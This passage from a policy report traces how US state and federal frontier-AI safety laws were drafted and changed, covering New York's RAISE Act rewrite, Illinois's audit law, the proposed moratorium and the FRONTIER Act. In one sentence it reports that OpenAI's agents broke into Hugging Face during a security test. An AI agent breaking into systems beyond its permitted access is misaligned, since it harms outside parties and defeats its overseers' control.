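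Parts of the wording also suggest that the bill drew on SB 1047. Like SB 1047, an early version published by the New York State Senate directed courts to disregard a company's corporate structure if the company had set it up to avoid liability. It is harder to tell who else contributed, because the printed bill names only the legislators who introduced it, not any advocacy group that may have drafted parts of it. Industry sent suggestions, and in a May 2025 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, Bores said he had incorporated "probably 90%" of them. He was trying to win technology companies over at the time, so he may have overstated the figure. He also mentioned a group text in which legislators from about six states discussed similar bills.

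In the same interview, Bores listed outside audits and whistleblower protection among the bill's four main requirements. The final text that the legislature voted on in June, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), omitted both. It also narrowed a developer's responsibility for what others do with its model. The spring draft held a developer responsible if it had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The June text required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm, and that the misuse be foreseeable and preventable with reasonable precautions.

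*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the loss of the audits to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. This is consistent with Bores's account, though the report doesn't identify a company that asked for the change. Hochul weakened much else in the bill, but the dates show that the audit clause was gone before the bill reached her.

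### How the governor replaced the text

New York's governor can sign a bill on the condition that the legislature soon passes changes she has agreed on with the bill's sponsors. Such a change is known as a chapter amendment. In May, Bores had presented this as an advantage, because the version passed in June would not have to be final. He said he would be happy to swap in a better definition of a frontier model, for example, if industry and academics agreed on one.

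Hochul used the procedure to replace nearly all of the bill. Her proposal, obtained by City & State (2025), crossed out the entire text and substituted language taken almost verbatim from SB 53. She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The American Prospect reported that the two sides had ten days to negotiate. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025. Gounardes and Bores introduced the agreed amendment in January, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, eight days after the original act had been due to take effect. Her only formal explanation, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

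The amendment runs to 455 lines, more than twice the length of the law it replaced. San Francisco Public Press found that the industry-friendly provisions New York took from SB 53 match California's text by about 95%. That figure excludes the rest of the amendment, which includes rules that California lacks. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, found that New York had adopted most of California's legislative findings and many of its key definitions. The copying is evident in one of the findings in New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), which lists wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI for New Yorkers.

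The table follows the main clauses through four versions.

| Subject | Spring 2025 draft | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Law as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Same | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Banned | No ban | No ban |
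| Incidents to report | Those showing increased risk | Those showing increased risk, or actual critical harm | Mostly those that have caused harm | Mostly those that have caused harm |
| Time to report | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None | None |

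The last two columns show what the legislators won back in December. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) also reports a change to the wording of the rule on safety plans. Under California's law, a plan must describe how the company "approaches" various risks, while New York's law requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. The largest developers must file an ownership statement with the office and pay its costs. Gounardes called the result the strongest such law in the country, but San Francisco Public Press called it nearly indistinguishable from California's in its effects.

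### What the new words changed

Suppose again that a hacker copies Alder's model weights in March and nobody has been hurt yet. Under the June text, Alder had to tell the state within 72 hours if the theft was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Under the amendment, Alder has to report the theft only if it results in death or injury. The legislators won a deadline of 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, but if someone first uses the copy to hurt people in November, Alder's report would come eight months after the theft.

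New York's legislature passed the original clause in June 2025, three months before California made reporting depend on an injury. The dates therefore don't support San Francisco Public Press's description of the clause as Gounardes's way of avoiding a flaw in California's law. Gounardes later accepted the same injury requirement for New York. He told the newspaper that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that the legislators had failed to persuade it otherwise.

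The ban on unsafe releases was the June text's strongest rule. Suppose Alder's tests find that a new model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Under the ban, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to $10 million and a court order against the release. Under the amended law, Alder must publish a summary of the test results and follow its own safety plan. Releasing the model breaks the law if the plan rules that out, but Alder's executives can release it if the plan leaves the decision to them.

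The new test of company size matters most for Birch, which trained a very large model but earns only $90 million a year. If it spent $150 million of its investors' money on the computing, the June text would have applied to it in full. Under the amendment, Birch must publish basic information about its model and report serious incidents. But the penalties section covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so Birch could apparently ignore both duties without risking a fine under this law.

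The amendment also dropped a clause on distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. An anonymous source in Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* complained that this "let China off the hook", because DeepSeek had reportedly trained its models that way. Dropping the clause may matter less than the complaint suggests. Even under the June text, a company that distilled models had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, and developers use distillation largely because it is cheap.

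### The pressure on Hochul

Bores's 2026 run for Congress gave opponents of his bill a way to attack it. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a campaign fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers, who include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pledged $100 million. In the week Hochul sent legislators her rewrite, the fund attacked Bores in an advertisement, saying the RAISE Act would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules". Its spokesman told WRVO (2025) that it wanted a consistent national framework.

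Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the American Innovators Network, spent more than $100,000 on online advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages against the bill. Gounardes joked that, according to these messages, the RAISE Act would destroy rainbows and leave children without ice cream. He also said he and Bores felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists while negotiating the amendment.

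The investor Ron Conway and the trade association Tech:NYC, who both opposed the bill, held fundraisers for Hochul's re-election campaign. Bores, who supported the bill, also held one, which raised nearly $250,000. Hochul's spokeswoman, Kristin Devoe, said donations had no effect on government decisions. In one poll, 84% of New Yorkers favoured the bill, and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received supported it.

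Someone who had seen Hochul's rewrite told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." That is a guess, and an advertisement released the same week is unlikely to have prompted the rewrite by itself. An earlier threat could have, since the super PAC had been working to defeat Bores since November. Phillips-Robins and Singer think Hochul probably saw California's approach as less likely to provoke industry. If so, the campaign influenced the law without supplying any of its text, because SB 53 was already law and the governor only had to be persuaded to copy it.

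There is better evidence that OpenAI lobbied Hochul to do this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who opposed the company over SB 53, said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that it had pressed her to align New York's bill with California's. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told the same outlet that its lobbyists had been particularly successful in both states by working through the governors. Both men had reason to exaggerate OpenAI's influence, Calvin to criticise it and Lehane to claim credit, but both said the company worked through the governor. Neither account shows that OpenAI asked her to copy California's whole text. Lapowsky's sources said the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had wanted, since the association preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. Hochul may have copied everything because it was quicker than arguing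 over each clause and because a law that the biggest companies already had to follow was easy to defend.

### OpenAI's bill in Illinois

Illinois legislators were considering several AI safety bills in spring 2026. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, presented SB 3444. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes the bill as an OpenAI initiative. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety plan and a report on the model and had followed the plan before release.

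The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* supports the claim about OpenAI. It offers developers with a similar safety plan the two alternatives that OpenAI asked California to accept in 2025: the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The match is hard to explain unless OpenAI's lawyers at least supplied the idea, though it doesn't prove that they drafted the bill.

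Another part of SB 3444 seems to come from the RAISE Act, or from a source they share. Both define critical harm in almost the same words, as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a crime that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. SB 3444 used the definition to exempt companies from paying for such disasters, which New York's legislature had required them to prevent.

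Suppose terrorists use Alder's model to make a chemical weapon and seriously injure 150 people. Alder published a safety plan and followed it, but the plan was careless. Under SB 3444, the victims could not have held Alder liable unless they proved that it had acted recklessly or intentionally. The bill covered only large disasters, so if the same attack had injured 90 people and done less than $1 billion in damage, the victims could have sued Alder for ordinary negligence.

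SB 3444 also widened the definition of a frontier model by changing "and" to "or". In the RAISE Act, a frontier model had to take more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million in computing (or be distilled from such a model). Under SB 3444, meeting either threshold was enough. The change would have protected more companies from lawsuits, whereas a broader definition usually brings more companies under a law's duties. Cedar, whose model took 4 × 10^25 operations, would have qualified if the computing had cost over $100 million.

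Anthropic opposed the bill, which its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, who studies AI liability at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically ignores a company's state of mind when a highly dangerous activity causes harm, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set a very low bar for companies. OpenAI replied that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The bill's publication duties might have reduced that risk a little, but California already imposed similar duties without offering immunity in return.

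Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, a bill by Senator Mary Edly-Allen that combined safety plans for frontier models with rules to protect children from chatbots. The bill's findings closely resemble those that New York had taken from California. Neither company's first choice became law. SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety*, while the legislature moved ahead with a third bill.

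### SB 315 and its audits

Edly-Allen also sponsored that bill, SB 315, in the Senate, and Representative Daniel Didech, another Democrat, sponsored it in the House. She had earlier introduced SB 3312, which had the same title and much of the same content. Didech had proposed audits before New York did. His February 2025 bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would have made developers hire a reputable outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety plans, but it didn't become law.

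The Senate-passed text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, shows more about the bill's sources than its sponsors have disclosed. Its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are the ones New York took from California. It follows New York's amendment in setting a 72-hour deadline and in barring the largest developers from operating in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But the section on safety plans requires a company to describe how it "approaches" risks, which is California's wording rather than New York's stricter version.

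Illinois's audit clause is closest to the one New York's legislature discarded in 2025. Both require a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" and to have the lead auditor sign a report that assesses the company's internal controls in detail. Illinois's drafters may have taken this language from the early New York draft, or both states may have borrowed it from California, where SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53 also required outside audits. The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, was also active in Illinois, and its policy director testified at the April hearing. The group may have supplied the text, but its involvement doesn't prove that it did.

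Several outsiders helped to revise the clause. Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. They clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should contain and how to protect companies' secrets, and legislators also postponed the effective date from 2027 to 2028. The resulting rules work like this:

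- From 2028, a developer above the revenue threshold hires an auditor with experience in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
- The auditor sees the unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. The company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking.
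- The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations. The early New York draft had asked for any identified instance of noncompliance.
- Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

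OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315. Fernandez said that enforceable accountability mattered more as models became more powerful. Lehane said that a strong government role gives the public confidence in AI, and said openly that he wanted to halt or reverse growing opposition to the technology. Both companies also had commercial reasons to accept the bill. They already had to follow most of its rules in California, and it would hold their main competitors to the same ones. It gave private citizens no right to sue, and its highest penalty was $3 million. For auditors, it refers to generally accepted standards and best practices rather than having a state agency write binding rules, which Anthropic had objected to in California in 2024.

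Calvin had expected OpenAI to ask Illinois to drop the audits to match the other two states. He called its endorsement a pleasant surprise and thought it looked like a deliberate change of course after the company realised that some of its earlier tactics weren't working. The criticism of SB 3444 a month earlier may have contributed.

Trade groups opposed the audits. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that the requirement was premature, because nobody had yet certified any auditors or settled on methods and safety standards. TechNet complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights answered that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will give them a reason to do so. It also pointed out that the audit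 is modest, since an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own plan and doesn't judge the plan itself.

The last point addresses much of TechNet's complaint, but it is also the law's main weakness. If Alder promises that it "may" consult outside experts, an auditor can never find that it broke the promise. Illinois's drafters didn't copy New York's requirement for detail, which would have made such vagueness harder to defend.

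### Testing "reverse federalism"

Lehane calls OpenAI's state strategy "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, the company would persuade several large states to pass matching laws, which would then work as a national standard. He told Politico he modelled the plan on the technology industry's success with state privacy laws. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* reported that by September 2026 OpenAI had hired three senior people for state policy, including a Republican to cover the Southeast and a former Obama official to cover the Northeast.

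Lehane counts California and New York as early successes of the plan, but Calvin said everything OpenAI did before Illinois looked "extremely reactive and haphazard". The record mostly supports Calvin. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, asked for a way around parts of SB 53, and was still backing an Illinois bill in April 2026 that resembled neither state's law.

Legislators had their own reasons to match each other's laws. Before the RAISE Act, Bores had copied a California law that limits employers' claims to their workers' inventions. He said technology companies supported his bill, even though it restricted them, because an exact copy meant no extra work for them. Shared wording therefore needn't favour industry, but the effect depends on whose wording the states share. For the AI laws, they shared a text that California had softened to meet companies' objections.

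The table compares the three laws as they now stand.

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Reported only after death or injury | Reported only after death or injury | Reported only after death or injury |
| Revenue at which the main duties begin | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
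| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that copying locked in California's limits. Within a year of California's late change on stolen weights, the same condition was law in three states. A legislator who wants to remove it will now hear that doing so would break a common standard. TechNet's Jarrett Catlin had already warned in April 2026 that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier". This obstacle is political, because the main developers operate nationwide, and if even one of the three states required them to report every serious theft, at least one government would find out in time. New York might be able to try this without a new law, because its new office can consider additional reporting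 requirements. Companies would probably argue, though, that the office can't override the definition in the statute.

For the same reason, an exact copy achieves less in AI safety than in privacy. Virginia's privacy law gave rights only to Virginians, so people in the next state got none until their own legislature acted. SB 53 already bound the companies, and as Lapowsky noted, repeating it in New York mainly gave a second attorney general the power to punish them. That has some value if California's attorney general is short of staff or reluctant to act.

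The lower rows show that the copied text became stricter as it spread. Illinois took New York's shorter deadline and higher penalty for repeat violations, restored the whistleblower rules that New York lacked, and added audits. The shared text probably made it easier to add stricter rules. Didech's 2025 bill included audits and failed. SB 315 added audits to rules that companies already had to follow elsewhere, so its opponents had only one major new requirement to attack. Two leading developers also supported SB 315, so the shared text doesn't fully explain its success.

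Illinois also gave its outside audit requirement some protection from weaker federal standards. All three states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of their own rules on reporting incidents, and Illinois lets such a standard replace its other rules too. But Illinois will recognise a federal standard only if it requires outside audits at least as rigorous as the state's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*. Congress could still override that condition by preempting the state laws altogether.

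## Congress: from a proposed halt on state laws to the FRONTIER Act

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws without replacing those laws with federal rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this measure from a budget bill. The next attempt was a bipartisan proposal for a federal law that would replace some state laws. It began as a 269-page draft in June 2026 and became a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. By November, its Democratic author had produced a version that left stronger state laws in place.

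### The moratorium: an idea in 2024, a clause in 2025

In May 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed that Congress declare a "learning period" for AI, a moratorium on new rules while the technology developed. One of his precedents was a 1998 law that temporarily stopped states from taxing internet access. His moratorium would have held back a new federal AI regulator as well as the states.

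On 11 May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published their part of President Trump's budget bill. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term covered software that produces a score or recommendation to guide a human decision, so Colorado could not have enforced its AI Act against a retailer that used software to rank job applicants. The clause came with no federal duties for companies.

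Thierer's part in supplying the idea is well documented, because he had published it a year earlier. There is no comparable evidence that he wrote the clause. The committee issued the text as its own and didn't name a drafter. Thierer testified in favour of a moratorium before one of the committee's panels on 21 May, a week after the committee had approved the wording. OpenAI had also asked for something similar in March, when it urged the White House to give AI companies relief from state laws. Comparing texts linked Workday's draft to bills in several states, but it is of little use here because Thierer had published an argument rather than a model bill.

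The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, admitted in June that she hadn't known it contained the moratorium.

In the Senate, the clause faced the Byrd rule, which lets senators strike from this kind of bill any provision that has little to do with the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition for states to receive grants from a federal broadband programme. Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee, later limited the condition to $500 million in new funding. On 29 June he agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, a concern of Tennessee's musicians. But the exemption covered only laws that did not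 place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, and on 1 July the Senate adopted her amendment to remove the clause.

The reasons for the Senate's changes are therefore much clearer than the origin of the House's text. The Byrd rule explains the broadband condition, and Blackburn's objections explain the exemptions. There was less opposition than the final margin suggests, though, since Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once the deal had collapsed.

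### The White House tries other routes

In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again circulating language to block state AI laws. They considered adding it to the annual defence bill but dropped the idea, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

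Trump then signed an executive order in December. Because a president cannot cancel a state law by order, the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws that Commerce considered too burdensome. The broadband instruction closely resembled the condition the Senate had rejected five months earlier. The Justice Department carried out its instruction in April 2026, when it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado.

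### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, still wanted Congress to override state laws. According to LawAI, which researches law and AI, he spent months looking for a Democratic partner before persuading Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On 4 June 2026 they released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text for comment before formal introduction.

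The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) carries a 2 June file stamp under Obernolte's name, in the format that the House's drafting lawyers use. Those lawyers evidently produced the formal text, as they normally do, but the stamp doesn't show who gave them the wording.

Many of the draft's sections came from earlier bills. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists 12 that it incorporated, on subjects including fraud, teacher training and the cooling of data centres. Four were Obernolte's own, among them a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. Two came from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and one from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. Although the draft included his bills, Lieu and the other co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according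 to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

The part on advanced models came largely from state law. DLA Piper found that the sections on transparency, audits and whistleblowers borrowed heavily from California, New York and Illinois. Rep. Lori Trahan's office wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, making their rules national while still letting state attorneys general help enforce them.

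The same document used a different word, "preempt", for two other California laws. One makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and the other requires companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would have overridden the first and part of the second, and replaced them with voluntary federal standards at most. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. For three years, states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, whether or not Congress had copied it. Reporters disagreed about the effect. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) said Illinois's law would survive, which contradicts what Trahan's staff said.

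Federalising a rule could also weaken it. The draft gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. These are California's deadlines, and they would have replaced the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois. But a company that broke the federal rules could have faced a penalty of up to $1 million a day, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Alder, the largest of the invented companies, could have owed $30 million for failing to publish a safety plan for 30 days.

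The draft drew opposition from people and groups that agreed on little else. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Roll Call that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake". ARI had already begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". The leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the audits because they might expose trade secrets, but another trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, praised the draft.

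### What changed in July

Obernolte, Trahan and the four colleagues who had backed the June draft introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) described the bill as developed from the June framework. The bill kept the draft's rules for frontier models and left out its long sections on jobs, education and research. The table compares the two versions, using the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte) and the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

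| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Those aimed at the development of AI models, for three years | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits, verification and incident reporting |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over three years |
| Licensed verifiers | For all companies with the main duties | Only for those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
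| Agency rules | Minimum standards optional | Minimum standards due within 180 days |
| Power to halt a model | None | Emergency orders |
| Whistleblowers | Protected from retaliation | No provision |

The new preemption clause covered fewer subjects, so California could probably have kept its law on training data, which isn't about catastrophic risk. But the summary named the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets, and it gave no expiry date. The clause also barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations". A court would have had to decide what "new" meant, because the word seems to exempt existing laws but the list of targets suggests that they weren't safe.

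The June draft had given private bodies called independent verification organisations two jobs: checking whether a company followed its safety plan and judging whether the plan was good enough. The July bill separated them. Companies with the main duties would hire an ordinary outside auditor each year to check whether they followed their plans. Only the very largest would also need a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their plans were good enough. Illinois's audits don't include that judgement.

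Verifiers would judge whether a company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier thinks that Alder's new model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and that it will otherwise bring benefits worth $20 billion:

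expected loss = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The benefits are twice the expected loss, so the model could pass, even though few people would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing. The definition does not specify how to value lives, or whether it matters that Alder's customers get most of the benefits while strangers bear the risk. Federal officials could have filled some of these gaps when they wrote the rules for verifiers.

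The bill gave those officials more to write and firmer deadlines. A new under secretary of commerce would have had 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety plans, rules for licensing verifiers, and tests for when a change to a model or plan was large enough to matter. The under secretary could have raised the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lowered them. If a better training method made it possible to build an equally dangerous model with half the computing, the government could not have lowered the threshold of 10^26 operations to cover it. The bill's thresholds were therefore less flexible than the easily updated ones that California's expert working group had recommended.

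The new spending test would have helped identify companies with heavy investor funding but little revenue. Birch, with $90 million in yearly revenue, fell below the June threshold. Under the July bill, it would have had the main duties if it had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. A laboratory with no revenue would still not have had those duties, however much it spent.

The emergency power would let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model, or its release, if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. But the bill dropped whistleblower protection. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation complained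 that employees would have no route for reporting violations of the new rules.

### Tracing the July text

Several passages in the bill matched earlier state legislation. It required a company to "retain a third party to perform an independent audit", wording that Illinois had used and New York's legislature had deleted in 2025. Like Illinois, it barred the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. It counted an incident as catastrophic if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, the number that a committee of California's Assembly had substituted for 100. It also repeated three exclusions, including one for publicly available information, that California's legislators had added after trade associations objected to SB 53. Industry may not have had to lobby for those exclusions again to get them into the federal bill.

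Industry lost some of what it had won in California. The July bill treated any theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, while California counts a theft only if someone is hurt.

The scheme for licensed verifiers has a different history, and Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, is a plausible source of the idea. In 2025 it backed California's SB 813, which proposed a similar system of state-approved private verifiers. Fathom welcomed the federal bill as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification, and Trahan's announcement, as carried by Capitol Releases, quoted its chief executive, Andrew Freedman. But an endorsement doesn't show that Fathom supplied the clauses, and by June 2026 a Virginia law had already directed state officials to study the same approach.

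A drafting error also suggests that the FRONTIER Act began outside the House's drafting office. The bill numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but later sections cite them by letter. The rule on thresholds, for example, refers to subsections (k), (l), (o) and (v), which don't exist. Those letters match the 11th, 12th, 15th and 22nd definitions. Someone probably wrote the definitions as a lettered list, the usual style in California's codes, and someone else renumbered them in the House's style without correcting every reference. A congressional aide adapting California's law could have written the original text as easily as a nonprofit or a company.

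### Trahan's revision and two rival bills

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted to add rules on containing models. He was Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, a coalition that included Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, both sponsors of SB 1047, wrote to the Senate asking for binding safety standards written by the government, compulsory independent evaluations, and a federal law that left states free to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

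Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version would not preempt stronger state laws but would still set no binding federal safety standards. The coalition therefore got one of its main requests but not another. Its letter may have helped, but Democrats had also won control of both houses of Congress by then, which made it easier for Trahan to drop a concession to Republicans.

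Obernolte was not formally on the revised bill by early December, though Trahan said they were still talking. He had sought a Democratic partner so that Congress could override state laws, but the revised bill would no longer do so. Many AI companies had supported a federal law because they wanted to deal with only one set of rules. Under the revised bill, a company operating in Illinois would have to satisfy both the new federal regulator and Illinois's auditors.

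Two rival proposals go further than Trahan's. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They first published an outline, on the same day as Trahan's summary (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

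Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, whereas the other two rely on independent verifiers. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities. It could require meaningful human oversight of research, which could in effect ban fully automated AI development. Most of these measures would begin only after 18 months. Neither bill overrides stronger state laws.

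Much less is known about who drafted these two bills. Hashim and colleagues name the members of Congress behind each bill but no outside drafter. Congress, unlike California, does not list a bill's outside sponsors, so a nonprofit or company could have written whole sections of either bill without being named. Anthropic, by contrast, put its name on the federal bill it drafted.

### The staff who write the drafts

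Few congressional aides have technical training, and most cover several subjects. An aide who also handles farming and veterans' affairs would find a chapter on licensing AI verifiers hard work. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science and technology. Obernolte's degree makes him unusual even among members who specialise in technology.

Outside organisations therefore send Congress technical experts as fellows and pay their salaries. Politico reported in 2023 that companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It had earlier reported that Open Philanthropy, which had also funded the Center for AI Safety, was paying for fellows in Congress through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Both the companies and the safety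 movement were providing something close to Hall and Deardorff's legislative subsidy by supplying people. A fellow can attend meetings closed to lobbyists and work on a draft before anyone outside knows it exists.

The organisations said that donors did not direct the fellows' work. Even if that is true, donors may still have influence, because they decide which kinds of expert Congress can borrow. Politico's reports predate the 2026 bills and do not connect any fellow to a clause in them. Under the June draft, before an outside fellow, consultant or contractor did AI work for a federal agency, that person and the agency's head would have had to certify that the work did not include inherently governmental functions. The rule did not cover Congress, where fellows help to write the laws.

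Industry also pays for shorter contacts with congressional staff. The investigative outlet Sludge reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) that a dozen congressional aides spent three days in Austin, Texas, in late May 2026. The ITI Institute, an affiliate of the Information Technology Industry Council, paid for the trip. The aides met executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies that were lobbying for federal preemption. Four days after the aides returned, Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, which included preemption.

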